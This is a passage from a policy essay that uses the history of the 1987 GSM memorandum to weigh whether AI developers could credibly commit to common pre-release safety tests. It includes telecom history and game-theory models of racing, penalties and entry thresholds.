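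State-owned operators had another obligation, and this one was binding. The ITU describes a Council decision of December 1986 that required member states and their telephone administrations to use official European standards in public procurement. A state operator in the Community that wanted a digital network would therefore have found it hard to buy anything but GSM once GSM had become an official standard. The decision did not require it to buy a network at all, or by any date, and the memorandum added that commitment.

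Temple says that governments in the Community later copied the British policy of licensing two competing mobile operators and tied it explicitly to GSM. They chose the winners by "beauty contest", in which officials compare the applicants' plans instead of selling the licence to the highest bidder.

The most important new licensee was Mannesmann, which had not signed the memorandum at Copenhagen but won the right to build a second network in Germany. Temple calls it the "critical lead engine" in bringing phones to market and says it had no other choice. Unlike the state operator, Mannesmann had no analogue network to earn money from while it waited. Ericsson took its first GSM order from Vodafone in 1988, but its historians describe Mannesmann's order as the major starting shot, in a country where Ericsson had never operated.

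### How much of the credibility came from the memorandum

The Bonn declaration, the Directive and the memorandum came within four months of each other in 1987, so nobody can cleanly separate their effects on suppliers. The people who took part mostly credit the memorandum. Hillebrand and colleagues write that it gave the project "significantly increased credibility", and Manninen reports this as the predominant view in the literature and among his interviewees. Temple, who had the most reason to exaggerate the memorandum's importance, calls it pivotal but lists the spectrum and the licences alongside it.

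France, Germany, Britain and Italy would probably have built GSM networks without the memorandum. France and Germany had committed to the committee's standard in 1984, and all four had adopted the 1991 date at Bonn. This makes it hard to believe the ITU's stronger claim that there would have been no networks, phones or service without the memorandum. The memorandum did bring in nine more countries, and it led to the joint tender, which showed suppliers the demand all at once.

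*International Cooperation and the Logic of Networks* gives the European Commission more of the credit, arguing that its initiatives provided "pivotal supranational leadership". The ITU quotes the same sentence, so its agreement is hardly independent. The Commission did help to secure the frequencies, and the operators could not have kept their promise without them. But operators in Sweden, Norway and Finland also signed, although their countries were outside the Community and neither the Directive nor the Recommendation applied there.

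State ownership only partly explains why suppliers believed the operators. CEPT's members were already state monopolies during the years when, as Haug recalls, they followed its standards poorly, so ownership alone had not made their commitments reliable. It did reassure suppliers that these operators would stay in business, because a monopoly with income from every telephone in the country was unlikely to go bankrupt before 1991. But Vodafone and Mannesmann, the two customers that stand out in Ericsson's account, were private companies with domestic rivals. This is mildly encouraging for AI developers, which are also private and competing, although both companies depended on their governments for radio frequencies and a licence to operate.

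It seems most plausible that the memorandum was responsible for the timing and much of the size of the first orders, and that governments made it possible to fulfil them. From about 1990 the licences probably mattered more, because they created operators that earned nothing until their GSM networks opened.

### Who could be the buyer in AI

Copying the mechanism of 1987 would require somebody to promise to buy something, because a promise by AI developers to test their own models would not guarantee any supplier a sale. The buyers could be the developers' large customers, governments, or the developers themselves if they paid outside companies to test their models.

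Large customers are the closest match to the operators. A group of banks, hospitals and software companies could promise that from a set date they would buy only models that had been through the common tests. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would then be in the position Ericsson and Nokia were in, with a specified product to deliver to known buyers by a known date. An entry threshold would make sense here too, since one bank that insisted on tested models would have little influence over any of the three developers.

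But the operators could choose among half a dozen equipment suppliers, while a customer that wants the most capable model has about three developers to choose from. If none of them agreed to the tests, customers would have to break their promise or use a weaker model. Customers also have a narrower interest in the tests than the operators had in GSM. An operator gained directly from cheaper phones and from visitors' calls. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, most of the harm will fall on people outside the bank that bought it. Customers would probably pay for tests of reliability and data leaks before tests of catastrophic risks.

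Governments bear more of those wider costs and also buy AI models. They could require common tests in public purchasing, much as the 1986 decision required European standards. The effect would depend on how much a developer earned from public contracts. Governments had more power over the operators in 1987 because they controlled the radio spectrum. Frontier developers currently need nothing comparable from the state to release a model. A legislature could require a licence for release, but developers would then be obeying a law, and a voluntary memorandum would add little beyond an earlier start.

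If developers bought outside testing, they could remain the signatories, as the proposal intends, and testing companies would take the place of the equipment suppliers. Suppose a test of whether a model would help with biological weapons costs $6 million to build and $200,000 to run on one model. A developer that tests four models a year would pay $1.7 million per model in the first year if it paid for the test alone. Three such developers sharing the test would pay $700,000 per model. That is a worthwhile saving, and a testing company could invest with more confidence if it knew it would have three customers. The saving is still much smaller than the tenfold fall in price that Temple wanted for phones, because three companies testing a dozen models will never be a mass market.

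Developers may also not want the safety tests they buy to work well. An operator that bought a bad base station lost calls and then customers, so it had good reason to insist on good equipment. A developer that buys a weak safety test gets a reassuring result and may be able to release its model sooner. A memorandum among developers would therefore need someone else to decide which tests were good enough, perhaps the same governments or large customers that lack the leverage to act as buyers by themselves.

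Developers could copy the step from promise to contract more directly. Within about a year of signing, each could order several years of testing from an outside company. A developer that later dropped out would owe that company money, and the company would have a good reason to sue for it.

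## What was ready by 1991, what was late, and later memoranda of the same kind

The suppliers that won contracts in autumn 1988 had less than three years to deliver, because the operators planned to open their networks in July 1991. Working networks existed by the end of 1991, but customers mostly lacked phones that anyone was allowed to sell them.

### What was ready

The GSM committee kept to the timetable by reducing what it had to finish. In 1989 CEPT had handed the committee to a new body, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), which admitted manufacturers as full members. By 1990 the engineers could see they would not finish every planned feature in time, so they put the essential ones into a first version, Phase 1, and left the rest for a second. Hillebrand and colleagues write that the committee froze Phase 1 in January 1990, 18 months before the planned opening,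 when the specifications ran to about 5,000 pages. After that the engineers could correct errors and fill gaps but not add features, so suppliers knew what they had to build.

Phase 1 covered telephone calls, roaming, call forwarding and call barring. Text messages and most data services went into Phase 2, which ETSI did not freeze until October 1995. The engineers made sure Phase 1 phones would work on Phase 2 networks, so early customers went without some features but did not have to replace their phones.

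Cutting the scope of an AI safety standard to meet a deadline would be riskier than opening a phone network without fax. The hardest evaluations are the most likely to be unfinished by the deadline, and if the standard took effect without them, a developer could release a dangerous model that had passed every required test.

In 1990 several operators ran validation systems, trial installations that exposed mistakes in the specifications. Suppliers had the first GSM systems running at the Telecom '91 exhibition.

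Sources disagree about when the first public service began. WirelessMoves' *20 Years Ago The GSM MoU Was Signed* (2007) dates the opening of the Finnish network Radiolinja, now called Elisa, to three and a half years after the signing, which would be spring 1991. Tech Insider dates the start of Radiolinja's service to January 1992, and Hillebrand (2007), in *Milestones of the GSM/UMTS Development*, also puts the first commercial networks in 1992. Radiolinja probably had a working network in 1991 but hardly any customers until the following year. The memorandum did not define what counted as opening, so on a generous reading Finland met the deadline. But Radiolinja had not promised anything in Copenhagen, since it was founded only in 1988, as a private competitor to the Finnish state operator.

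Most of the others opened a year or two late. Tech Insider counts 13 networks in seven areas at the end of 1992, and 32 in 18 areas a year later. Operators from 13 countries had signed the memorandum in September 1987, so if an area is a country, at least six of those countries had no service at the end of 1992. Coverage was also late. The Council of the European Communities had asked for service in the major cities by 1993, but Tech Insider lists that milestone under 1995.

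A delay of one or two years was respectable for a project that began in 1982 and depended on a dozen governments and half a dozen suppliers. Testing the phones took longer.

### Why so few phones were approved

A faulty phone can disturb other people's calls, so European governments required official testing, known as type approval, to check that a phone met the standard before anyone could sell it. In the mid-1980s each country did its own testing, so a phone meant for roaming across the European Community would have had to pass twelve times.

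Temple told Sharpe that he worked on a scheme in which one laboratory would test a telephone and every other country would accept the result. His minister, Norman Tebbit, thought it gave away British sovereignty, because the European Commission would oversee it. Tebbit told him to arrange the scheme through CEPT instead, with votes weighted by country. CEPT had no voting system, so Temple spent twelve months negotiating one. These may be the weights later used in the memorandum's entry threshold. Tebbit had moved on by the time Temple reported success, and the new minister's office replied only "Noted".

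After countries agreed to accept each other's test results, engineers still had to write the tests. For example, the standard might require a phone to transmit only during its own time slot. A test of that requirement has to specify what signal the laboratory sends, what it measures and how much error it allows. Engineers could not finish the test for a feature until the feature stopped changing, so the people writing the tests were among the last to start and had the same deadline as everyone else.

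The laboratories also needed a system simulator, a machine that imitates a GSM network so that a laboratory can see how a phone responds. Testing on a real network would not have worked as well, because a phone that passed on a German network might have worked only with equipment from the German operator's supplier, and a French regulator would have had little reason to trust the result. Hillebrand and colleagues write that the signatories' organisation specified one simulator and coordinated its purchase for several operators. That made results comparable between laboratories, but it also meant that every phone maker had to wait if the simulator was late.

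The full tests were not ready for the opening, so regulators agreed on a temporary scheme. CEPT's *Type Approval Procedures and Free Circulation for GSM Mobile Stations* (1993) sets out the terms, which the regulators first adopted in Lisbon in 1991 and revised in Madrid in 1992. A laboratory would test only the phone's speech functions, on an interim simulator. At first it would accept only phones with an accessible antenna socket, so that it could attach a cable. Every European country with a GSM network would then accept the approval.

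In return, the manufacturer had to declare that it had designed the phone to meet the full standard, apply for full approval at the same time, and promise in writing to repair or replace any phone that later failed the full tests. The authorities could withdraw an interim approval immediately if a phone showed significant errors, and no interim approval could last beyond 1 January 1994.

Even the temporary scheme, which relied on a shortened test specification, was late. According to a British notice to trading partners, the WTO's *Specification for the Type Approval of Terminal Equipment* (1992), the signatories' organisation and a committee of European regulators adopted that specification only in April 1992. This was nine months after the planned opening. According to a second notice, the WTO's *GSM Mobile Station Conformity Specification* (1992), the European Commission was still inviting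 comments on a 166-page version until 7 August.

The permanent tests took until the end of 1993. ETSI's approval standard for GSM telephony, *TBR 9* (1993), is dated November. The Commission made the permanent standards compulsory on 21 December, and CORDIS's *Commission Decisions on public pan-European cellular digital mobile communications* gives 1 January 1994 as the latest date for laboratories to start using them. The last interim approvals expired that day, two and a half years after the planned opening and four years after the committee had frozen Phase 1.

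This is awkward for anyone who wants to copy the memorandum for AI. The operators promised networks and were roughly on time with them, while the common tests were the part that slipped most. AI developers would be promising only the common tests. (The European standards bodies writing technical standards for the EU's AI Act have also run late.)

The operators had a strong reason to hurry the tests. By law nobody could sell an unapproved phone, so an operator with a finished network lost income every month that the laboratories were not ready. If a common test for AI models is late, a developer can release its model anyway, unless a law or the memorandum forbids it. Without such a ban, the developer would lose nothing from the delay and might even prefer it.

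The interim scheme is a better example for AI developers than the original timetable. Regulators accepted an incomplete test on condition that it expired on a fixed date and that the manufacturer corrected any faults the full test later found. A developer that runs its model on its own computers could make the same promise, because it can change or withdraw the model for every user at once. This wouldn't work for models that people can download, because the developer can't recall the copies.

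### The patent dispute

The operators had more trouble with patents than with the tests. For decades telephone companies had done most of the industry's research in their own laboratories. Temple told Sharpe that these companies made their money from telephone calls, so they usually let their chosen suppliers use the resulting patents for free. The Franco-German research programme behind GSM planned to share its technology in the same way. When the operators discussed terms for GSM, the Italians wanted all patents to be free, while most of the others would accept "fair and reasonable" fees.

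Motorola, whose resistance had probably ended the British plan for a patent club, sold equipment and, according to Temple, tended to protect its own designs with patents. Iversen's *Patenting and Voluntary Standards* (2001) dates the start of the conflict to 1988, when the operators' terms were refused. He calls it the first case of its kind and says it was likely to happen because a patent gives its owner control over a piece of knowledge, while a standards committee wants everyone to use the knowledge it writes down.

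The signatories' organisation found a temporary solution for patents, which ETSI took over in 1989. ETSI did not approve even an interim patent policy until November 1994, when Tech Insider's count of GSM networks was approaching 69.

Meanwhile, Temple writes, the large suppliers' cross-licences effectively shared the technology among the main European companies. A company with no patents to trade had to pay each patent owner separately. Temple recalls that royalties came to about 25% of the price of a GSM phone. Ten owners could reach that total by each asking for 2.5%, which would not look unreasonable on its own.

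He tried to persuade ETSI to cap the total and send disputes to arbitration, but lost. He told Sharpe that he counts the patent question as "one of my failures". Bekkers, Verspagen and Smits (2002) reach a similar verdict in *Intellectual property rights and standardization*. They used patent statistics and manufacturers' declarations to ETSI to build a database of essential patents, those without which nobody can make a GSM product. The standard's designers had tried to prevent any one patent owner from blocking it, yet the finished standard contained many essential patents.

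AI developers could face a similar problem if the common tests used a method or a set of questions that one of them owned. The owner would have more bargaining power once the others had adopted it, so the others would do better to agree on terms before then.

### How fast GSM grew

Neither the missing phones nor the royalties held GSM back for long. It had about 250,000 users in 1992. Hillebrand gives 1 million in 1993, 10 million in 1995, 100 million in 1998 and 400 million in 2000, by which time most of the growth was unrelated to the original signatories. Europe had about 245 million mobile users in 2000, whereas a 1990 forecast was for fewer than 25 million.

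Nobody planned for that. Temple told Sharpe that GSM was "massively more successful than ever I dreamed".

Some of the demand for GSM was there by accident. Dupuis points out that French and German manufacturers, to protect their own business, had opposed buying Nordic or British analogue systems as a stopgap. As a result, two of Europe's largest countries reached the 1990s with few mobile customers and most of the 900 MHz band still empty. GSM operators there did not have to persuade many people to give up a phone they already had. Temple adds that it was critical for GSM networks to match the coverage of the analogue ones, and that operators' subsidies for phones helped.

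### ISDN, ERMES and DVB

European organisations signed several more memoranda in the years after Copenhagen, including one each on digital telephone lines (ISDN), paging (ERMES) and digital television (DVB).

| Memorandum | Signed | Signatories | Promise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM | 1987 | Telephone operators, mostly state monopolies | Open compatible mobile networks in 1991 | Most opened in 1992 or later, then spread worldwide |
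| ISDN | 1989 | Telephone operators, mostly state monopolies | Offer compatible digital lines | Incompatible at first, then overtaken by broadband |
| ERMES | 1990 | Paging operators | Open compatible paging networks | Standard completed, few users |
| DVB | 1993 | Broadcasters, manufacturers, network operators and regulators | Develop common standards for digital television | Widely adopted |

ISDN is the closest comparison, because many of the same operators signed both the GSM and ISDN memoranda. An ISDN line carried two digital channels of 64 kilobits a second and one of 16 over an ordinary telephone wire, so one person in a house could make a call while another used the internet. The modems of the time did not allow this.

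Temple gave Sharpe three reasons for its failure. One was that the operators never fully committed to a common system. The European Commission led the work, and the telephone monopolies resented its involvement in their business. The international standard also had gaps where countries had failed to agree. Each country filled them its own way, so the first national systems did not work together and no supplier got a Europe-wide market.

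He also blames the lack of competition. A monopoly had no need to invest in ISDN early, since customers who wanted a better line had no other supplier.

By the time the operators had a common version of ISDN, a cheap modem on an ordinary telephone line reached 56 kilobits a second, nearly as fast as one ISDN channel. Temple remembers ISDN costing around £250 a month for at most 128 kilobits, when the cable company where he then worked was offering up to a megabit for £30. On those figures, ISDN cost about 65 times as much for the same speed. Temple says the operators missed the opportunity at first because they lacked a standard, and later because they moved too slowly.

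His account needs some caution because he was only marginally involved in the ISDN work, he later sold a rival product, and the comparison favours his own project. He also concedes that Germany did much better with ISDN than Britain, which suggests that the technology was not hopeless. But his point about competition fits what happened in mobile telephony. Most of the GSM signatories were monopolies too, and they were late. The operators that stand out for speed, Radiolinja and Mannesmann, were new companies whose income depended on opening a GSM network.

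The outcome of ERMES, the European Radio Messaging System, is harder to explain by politics. ETSI's *Open Network Provision (ONP) study on standards for mobile services and paging* (1994) describes a project that followed almost the same path as GSM. It started in CEPT, moved to ETSI and had the support of a Community directive. The standard was complete by May 1994 and used the radio band more efficiently than the older paging code.

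But that older code, which came from the British Post Office, was already in universal use. ERMES offered a technical improvement but did not solve a compatibility problem, as GSM had by replacing national systems that did not work together. Then cheap mobile phones arrived that could make calls and receive text messages. Few people had any reason to buy a new kind of pager, so the paging operators lacked customers for a finished standard they had promised to use.

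DVB, the Digital Video Broadcasting project, worked much better, but its signatories agreed to develop standards together and did not set a common opening date. They hardly needed one, because the satellite broadcasters BSkyB and Canal+ were already, in Temple's words, "rushing at it".

Temple, one of the founders, also used DVB to correct his mistake over patents. He got the members to agree either to accept binding arbitration or to form a patent pool, in which owners license all their patents together on common terms. They disliked arbitration so much that they quickly formed the pool, and he says DVB never had GSM's patent problems.

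GSM had some protection against being overtaken that ISDN and ERMES lacked. European researchers were already working on its successor, the Universal Mobile Telecommunications System, and some wanted it to compete with GSM immediately. Temple was then chairman of ETSI's technical assembly. He told Sharpe that he put the new project under the chairman of the GSM committee, and that the two of them agreed to slow it down until GSM was established. Nobody could have slowed down the modem makers who overtook ISDN in this way.

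### How far GSM is a selected success

People who look for a precedent naturally choose one that worked. Iversen notes that a few visible successes in mobile communications overshadow many failed systems, such as Telepoint, a British service that let people make calls with a cordless phone near a public base station. Ingenia's *How to make a mobile technology revolution* makes a much stronger claim for the GSM approach, that no generation of mobile technology has failed in 30 years. This is true of the generations the article counts, all of which the industry developed through open international cooperation. The record is worse if the count includes other projects that relied on European cooperation. Digital radio, which Temple also worked on, is by his own account still struggling.

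Operators signed three memoranda promising to open a compatible service. GSM succeeded, ERMES failed, and ISDN failed in most countries. Three cases are too few to give a success rate, but they show that a signed promise by the right organisations was not enough. GSM also had customers who could not get what they wanted from existing systems, new operators in a hurry to open, and a technology that stayed ahead of its rivals for long enough.

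A common AI safety test would start with less in its favour than the GSM tests did. Few customers refuse to buy a model because its safety results are hard to compare with another company's. Competition made Radiolinja and Mannesmann open their networks sooner, but among AI developers it is more likely to speed up a model's release than its testing. Obsolescence is the most serious difficulty. The permanent tests for GSM phones were ready four years after Phase 1 was frozen, when the phones were still on sale. If AI developers took that long, the models they had designed the tests for would be several generations old.

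## Why each operator gained by keeping its promise, and whether an AI developer would

The memorandum set no penalty for breaking it, yet most signatories opened GSM networks within a year or two of the promised date. They had reason to, since an operator whose neighbours had chosen GSM would mainly have hurt itself by choosing anything else. An AI developer, by contrast, might gain by skipping a safety test.

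Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, gives a compact way to compare the two situations. In each two-party table below, each cell shows what the party on the left gets, then what the party along the top gets. The numbers are only illustrative.

### Choosing a radio standard

In early 1987 the Swedish operator preferred narrowband and the French one preferred wideband, but both wanted phones that would work in both countries.

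| | France: narrowband | France: wideband |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden: narrowband | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Sweden: wideband | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Suppose France and Sweden have agreed on narrowband, so France gets 2. If France alone goes back to wideband, it gets 0, because its subscribers can't roam and its suppliers are building for one country. Sweden would lose even more by leaving, so neither needs a court to hold it to the agreement. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither country can do better by changing only its own choice. Both using wideband is also an equilibrium, so they still have to agree on which of the two to choose.

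*Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) analyses the choice of standards as this kind of game, known as the "battle of the sexes". Everyone shares the benefit of compatibility (2 in the table), and the side whose technology wins gets an extra benefit (1 in the table). The extra benefit can come from patents, a head start in design or equipment already in use. If it is small, almost any way of choosing a standard will work, but as it grows the parties push harder for their own technology.

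Alcatel had a stake in wideband, but the two sides also had different customers in mind. According to Ericsson's *Wideband versus narrowband*, the Nordic countries took coverage of the whole population for granted, while France and Germany gave it low priority. Haug recalls that some commercial staff at the French administration thought mobile telephony was for large cities.

The table also suggests roughly how long France should have resisted. Accepting narrowband was worth 2 to France, while holding out was worth 3 if the others gave way and 0 if they did not. Holding out therefore made sense only if France thought the others were more than two-thirds likely to give way, which was hard to believe after Germany changed sides in March.

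*Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares a committee, which negotiates before anyone commits, with a market, in which one firm commits irrevocably and the rest follow. In Farrell and Simcoe's summary, the committee reaches a common standard more often, but the market is faster. GSM used some of each, with negotiation at Madeira and then a majority that Alcatel had to follow.

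The opening date was harder to enforce in this way. An operator that opened a year late lost a year of revenue but still got a compatible network, and probably cheaper phones because others had ordered first. This may partly explain why so many were late.

*International Cooperation and the Logic of Networks* credits GSM with giving European manufacturers a market large enough to make them world leaders. But Cabral and Salant (2009), in *Evolving Technologies and Standards Regulation*, argue that firms sharing one standard can benefit from each other's research and so spend less on their own. They suggest that two standards may be a "necessary evil". A common AI safety test could also discourage research, because a developer that invented a better test would pay for the work while its rivals shared the benefit.

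### Safety tests that delay a release

Now suppose two AI developers each have a model nearly ready, and a thorough safety test would delay either one by several weeks.

| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A skips | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B tests, A gets 3 by testing too but 4 by skipping, because skipping lets A release first. If B skips, A gets 0 by testing and 1 by skipping. Whatever B does, A gets 1 more by skipping, and the same is true of B. So both skip and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had tested. This is the prisoner's dilemma. If the developers signed a promise to test, each would still gain by breaking it.

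Trust would not help either. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give a condition for when a company should cooperate. Let p be the probability, in A's opinion, that B will test. A should test if

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

where A gets a if both test, b if it tests alone, c if it skips while B tests, and d if both skip. With the numbers in the table, the left side is 3p and the right side is 3p + 1. Testing falls short by 1 even if A is certain that B will test. Askell and colleagues conclude that cooperation becomes more likely with more trust, a larger shared gain, a smaller loss from cooperating alone, a smaller gain from exploiting the other side, or a worse result when nobody cooperates. In this table, trust starts to matter only once one of the payoffs has changed.

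*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

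If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of the n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1, where e is the enmity between teams. With μ and e both equal to 1, the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving the enmity cuts those risks to zero and 60%.

If the teams know each other's capabilities, the two-team risk at full enmity rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. A common safety test could add to this risk, since comparable results would help developers judge better how close their rivals are. But developers already learn a good deal from using each other's products, so the additional harm may be small.

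This model assumes a race with one finish line. Askell and colleagues point out that AI companies may instead be in a perpetual race to stay ahead, and that later entrants often do better than pioneers because they can learn from the pioneers' research. If releasing first is worth less than the table assumes, the payoff for skipping the tests alone could fall from 4 to below 3, and two developers that both tested would have no reason to stop testing.

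### What a penalty and an entry threshold change

Suppose the two developers sign an agreement with a penalty of 1.5 for skipping the test. A developer that skips while the other tests gets 2.5 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 it gets by testing. If both skip, each gets −0.5, which is less than it would get by testing alone. Any penalty above 1 would make testing the better choice whatever the other developer did.

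The penalty works only if inspectors catch enough of the cheats. If they catch half, a penalty of 1.5 averages 0.75, so skipping the tests yields 3.25 and is worthwhile again. To prevent that, they have to catch more than two-thirds.

Penalties seem to matter when other industries regulate themselves. Askell and colleagues compare Responsible Care, a programme run by the American chemical industry, with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects American nuclear plants. The nuclear programme has the better reputation, which they suggest may be because a government regulator can monitor it and impose meaningful sanctions.

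If A and B deal with each other repeatedly, B can also penalize A for skipping a test. Suppose B tests every model until A skips once, and then never tests again. By skipping, A gets 4 once and 1 for every later release, instead of 3 each time. Skipping benefits A only if it gives each release less than a third of the weight of the one before. Frontier developers release models often and presumably care about future ones more than that. But B has to find out that A skipped, and B would retaliate by releasing untested models, which would endanger other people and perhaps B itself. The threat also fails if one release could put A permanently ahead.

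An entry threshold solves a different problem, the risk that one developer tests alone. The agreement and its penalty would take effect only if both developers signed.

| | B signs | B does not sign |
|---|---|---|
| A signs | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| A does not sign | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Developer A cannot lose by signing, just as the 30-vote threshold in 1987 protected an operator from being the only buyer. But a threshold without a penalty would achieve nothing here, because each developer would again gain by skipping the test once the agreement took effect.

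*The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) illustrates the limits of a threshold with a town that needs a dike against a flood. Anyone who works on it while the others stay at home wastes effort worth 100. The mayor can remove that risk by promising to start only if enough people turn up. But a person who stays at home while the rest build gets 950, while someone who helps gets 900. The temptation to stay at home disappears only if the mayor refuses to start without everyone.

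Even then, the town may end up with no dike. If A expects B to refuse, A gains nothing by signing, and if signing has a small cost, such as lawyers' fees, A is better off refusing too. Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, are more optimistic. In their model, people pledge money for a streetlight, and a collector refunds it if the total falls short. They show that the outcomes are all efficient after excluding those that small mistakes would upset and those that depend on somebody making a choice that is never better than an alternative and sometimes worse. In the table above, refusing to sign is such a choice only if signing is free, because any cost makes refusing better when the other party refuses.

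Bagnoli and Lipman also assume that everyone knows how much the light is worth to everyone else, whereas AI developers don't know what a delay would cost their rivals. The collector in the model already holds the money, while a developer that signs has only promised to test later. To come closer to the model, each developer could pay a deposit that it would lose if it skipped the test.

Tabarrok's remedy for mutual refusal is to pay people who sign if too few others do. With a bonus of 0.5, A gets 1.5 instead of 1 by signing when B refuses, so A should sign whether or not it expects B to. If enough people sign, nobody has to pay the bonus. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) reports an experiment by Cason and Zubrickas in which such contracts increased the provision of public goods. A government or a foundation could make the same offer to AI developers. The offer would not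 persuade a developer that expected to lose more from the delay than it gained from its rivals' testing.

### Which table fits AI developers

Common tests could be worth more to developers than the prisoner's dilemma table shows. They would save duplicated work, reassure customers and perhaps prevent an accident that would bring strict regulation on the whole industry. If these benefits add 1.5 to what each developer gets when both test, raising it from 3 to 4.5, A should test if B tests and skip if B skips. Under Askell and colleagues' condition, testing is then worthwhile for A if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to test. A public promise with a date might create that much trust, even without a penalty for breaking it.

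The benefits are probably not that large. Saving a million dollars per model, as in the earlier example of shared testing, is unlikely to outweigh a lead of several weeks. Customers might pay more for a tested model, since Askell and colleagues expect them to have little information about safety otherwise, but mainly when the risks fall on the customers themselves.

Fear of an accident is a stronger motive, because a developer whose model caused one would suffer most of the commercial damage. In the table, that expected loss works like a penalty for skipping the tests. But a company can't lose more than it owns, so it may give too little weight to a catastrophe that would cost other people far more.

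Askell and colleagues, however, expect cooperation to be harder when the leading companies are close together, because a small delay can then change who is ahead. A company that acts alone may lose less than the 0 in the table implies, since Anthropic said in November 2026 that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. But one company's decision is weak evidence about what its rivals would do.

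Whether an AI developer would gain by keeping its promise probably depends on what it promised. Agreeing on a format for tests that developers already run, such as how many attempts a model gets at each question, is much like choosing a radio standard. Each developer may prefer its own format, but once the others have settled on one, a developer that reports differently looks evasive and gains little, unless the common format makes its model look unusually bad. Agreeing to add slow, difficult tests before release is closer to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by breaking the agreement whatever the other does. The GSM memorandum is therefore a reasonable model for agreeing on a shared format, but an agreement to run slow tests would need penalties, which the GSM operators did not need.

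### Five developers and a threshold of three

With more than two developers, some can stay outside an agreement and still benefit from it. Suppose there are five, and each has a payoff of 1 if nobody tests. Each developer that tests raises every developer's payoff by 1, including its own, because an accident that would hurt them all becomes less likely. But testing also lowers its own payoff by 2.

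| Developers that test | Each tester gets | Each of the others gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 4 | – |

Suppose an agreement takes effect when three developers sign, again with a penalty of 1.5 for skipping the tests. The three signatories get 2 each. None of them wants to withdraw, because the agreement would lapse and the developer that withdrew would get only 1. The two outsiders get 4 each without testing anything. An outsider that joined would get only 3, so the agreement stays at three members.

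Tabarrok finds the same pattern in general. With his bonus, exactly the required number sign and the rest benefit without signing. Here, any of ten groups of three developers could form, and each developer would rather the others signed, so they could spend a long time waiting for each other.

Governments face this problem with environmental treaties. Almost all of these treaties require a minimum number of countries to ratify them, but little is known about how well these thresholds work, according to *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015). In *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009) model countries that choose the threshold themselves, and find that only some of them sign. In an earlier version of the paper (2003), they use this result to explain why all the countries in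 a negotiation often accept a threshold even though some don't intend to sign. Those countries have a reason to accept it, because in the table an outsider gets 4 if the agreement takes effect and 1 if it does not. An AI developer that praised the terms of a memorandum might therefore have no plan to join it.

Requiring all five signatures would stop any developer from benefiting without signing. Each would get 4 by signing and only 1 by refusing. But a single refusal, for whatever reason, would leave all five without an agreement. If each developer independently had a 90% chance of signing, all five would sign only 59% of the time, while at least three would sign 99% of the time.

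A benefit reserved for signatories could also bring in outsiders. In the table, a fourth or fifth developer loses 1 by joining, so a benefit worth more than 1 would persuade it to join. Roaming was such a benefit for GSM operators. An AI memorandum could offer a certificate that large customers look for when buying a model. Reserving the tests for members would be worse, since outsiders would find it harder to test their models.

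### Few parties and one absentee

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups find it easier to provide shared benefits because each member receives a larger share. In the five-developer example, one developer's testing is worth 5 to the industry but only 1 to that developer, which is less than the cost of 2. If two developers shared the same total benefit, each would get 2.5 and test without any agreement. With three developers, each would get about 1.7, slightly too little to justify testing without an agreement.

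Research on environmental agreements broadly supports Olson. Barrett (1994) finds that agreements without an outside enforcer can achieve little when many countries share a resource. *Modesty may pay* gives the usual explanation, which is that the temptation to leave grows with the number of signatories. Stable groups are therefore small and do only slightly better than no agreement. The paper also notes that the standard model cannot explain why so many countries joined the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer.

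Karp and Simon (2012) reply that the pessimistic result comes from the particular examples economists have used. They show that under other conditions, large groups can stay together even when a lot is at stake, and cheaper pollution control can increase membership. By analogy, quicker and cheaper safety tests might lead more developers to join. AI companies also have an advantage over countries, because they can sign contracts that a court will enforce.

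According to Armstrong and colleagues, having fewer competitors also usually makes a race safer. But extra teams can reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than cutting corners. Only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, their formula gives a risk of 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five.

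Each absence does more harm in a small group. If France had refused to join in 1987, French subscribers would have been among the first to suffer. If Google stayed out of an AI memorandum, its customers might get new models sooner, and some of its rivals' customers might switch to it.

A developer that stays out of the agreement and takes business from the signatories can leave them worse off than if there were no agreement. In the five-developer example, suppose each outsider's earlier releases reduce every signatory's payoff by 0.6. Three signatories would then get 0.8 each, which is less than the 1 they get with no agreement, while four would get 2.4 each. Setting the threshold at four rather than three would therefore protect signatories from this loss.

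The size of that loss depends on how far behind the leaders the developer that stays out is. A developer several months behind is unlikely to overtake them during a three-week test, so the signatories would lose less business if the Chinese developers stayed out than if Anthropic, OpenAI or Google did. The Chinese developers' absence would matter more if the tests took months or the gap narrowed. The agreement also would not make the models of any developer that stayed out safer.

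## What a common AI safety test would have to specify

Two developers could sign the same promise to test whether their models can help with biological weapons, and then run tests that have almost nothing in common. A standard could prevent this by specifying some or all of four things, each of which had a counterpart in the approval of GSM phones.

| What a standard could fix | For a GSM phone | For an AI model |
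|---|---|---|
| Procedure | How a laboratory connects and measures the phone | How testers run a test and what they report |
| Content | The signals the laboratory sends | The questions or tasks |
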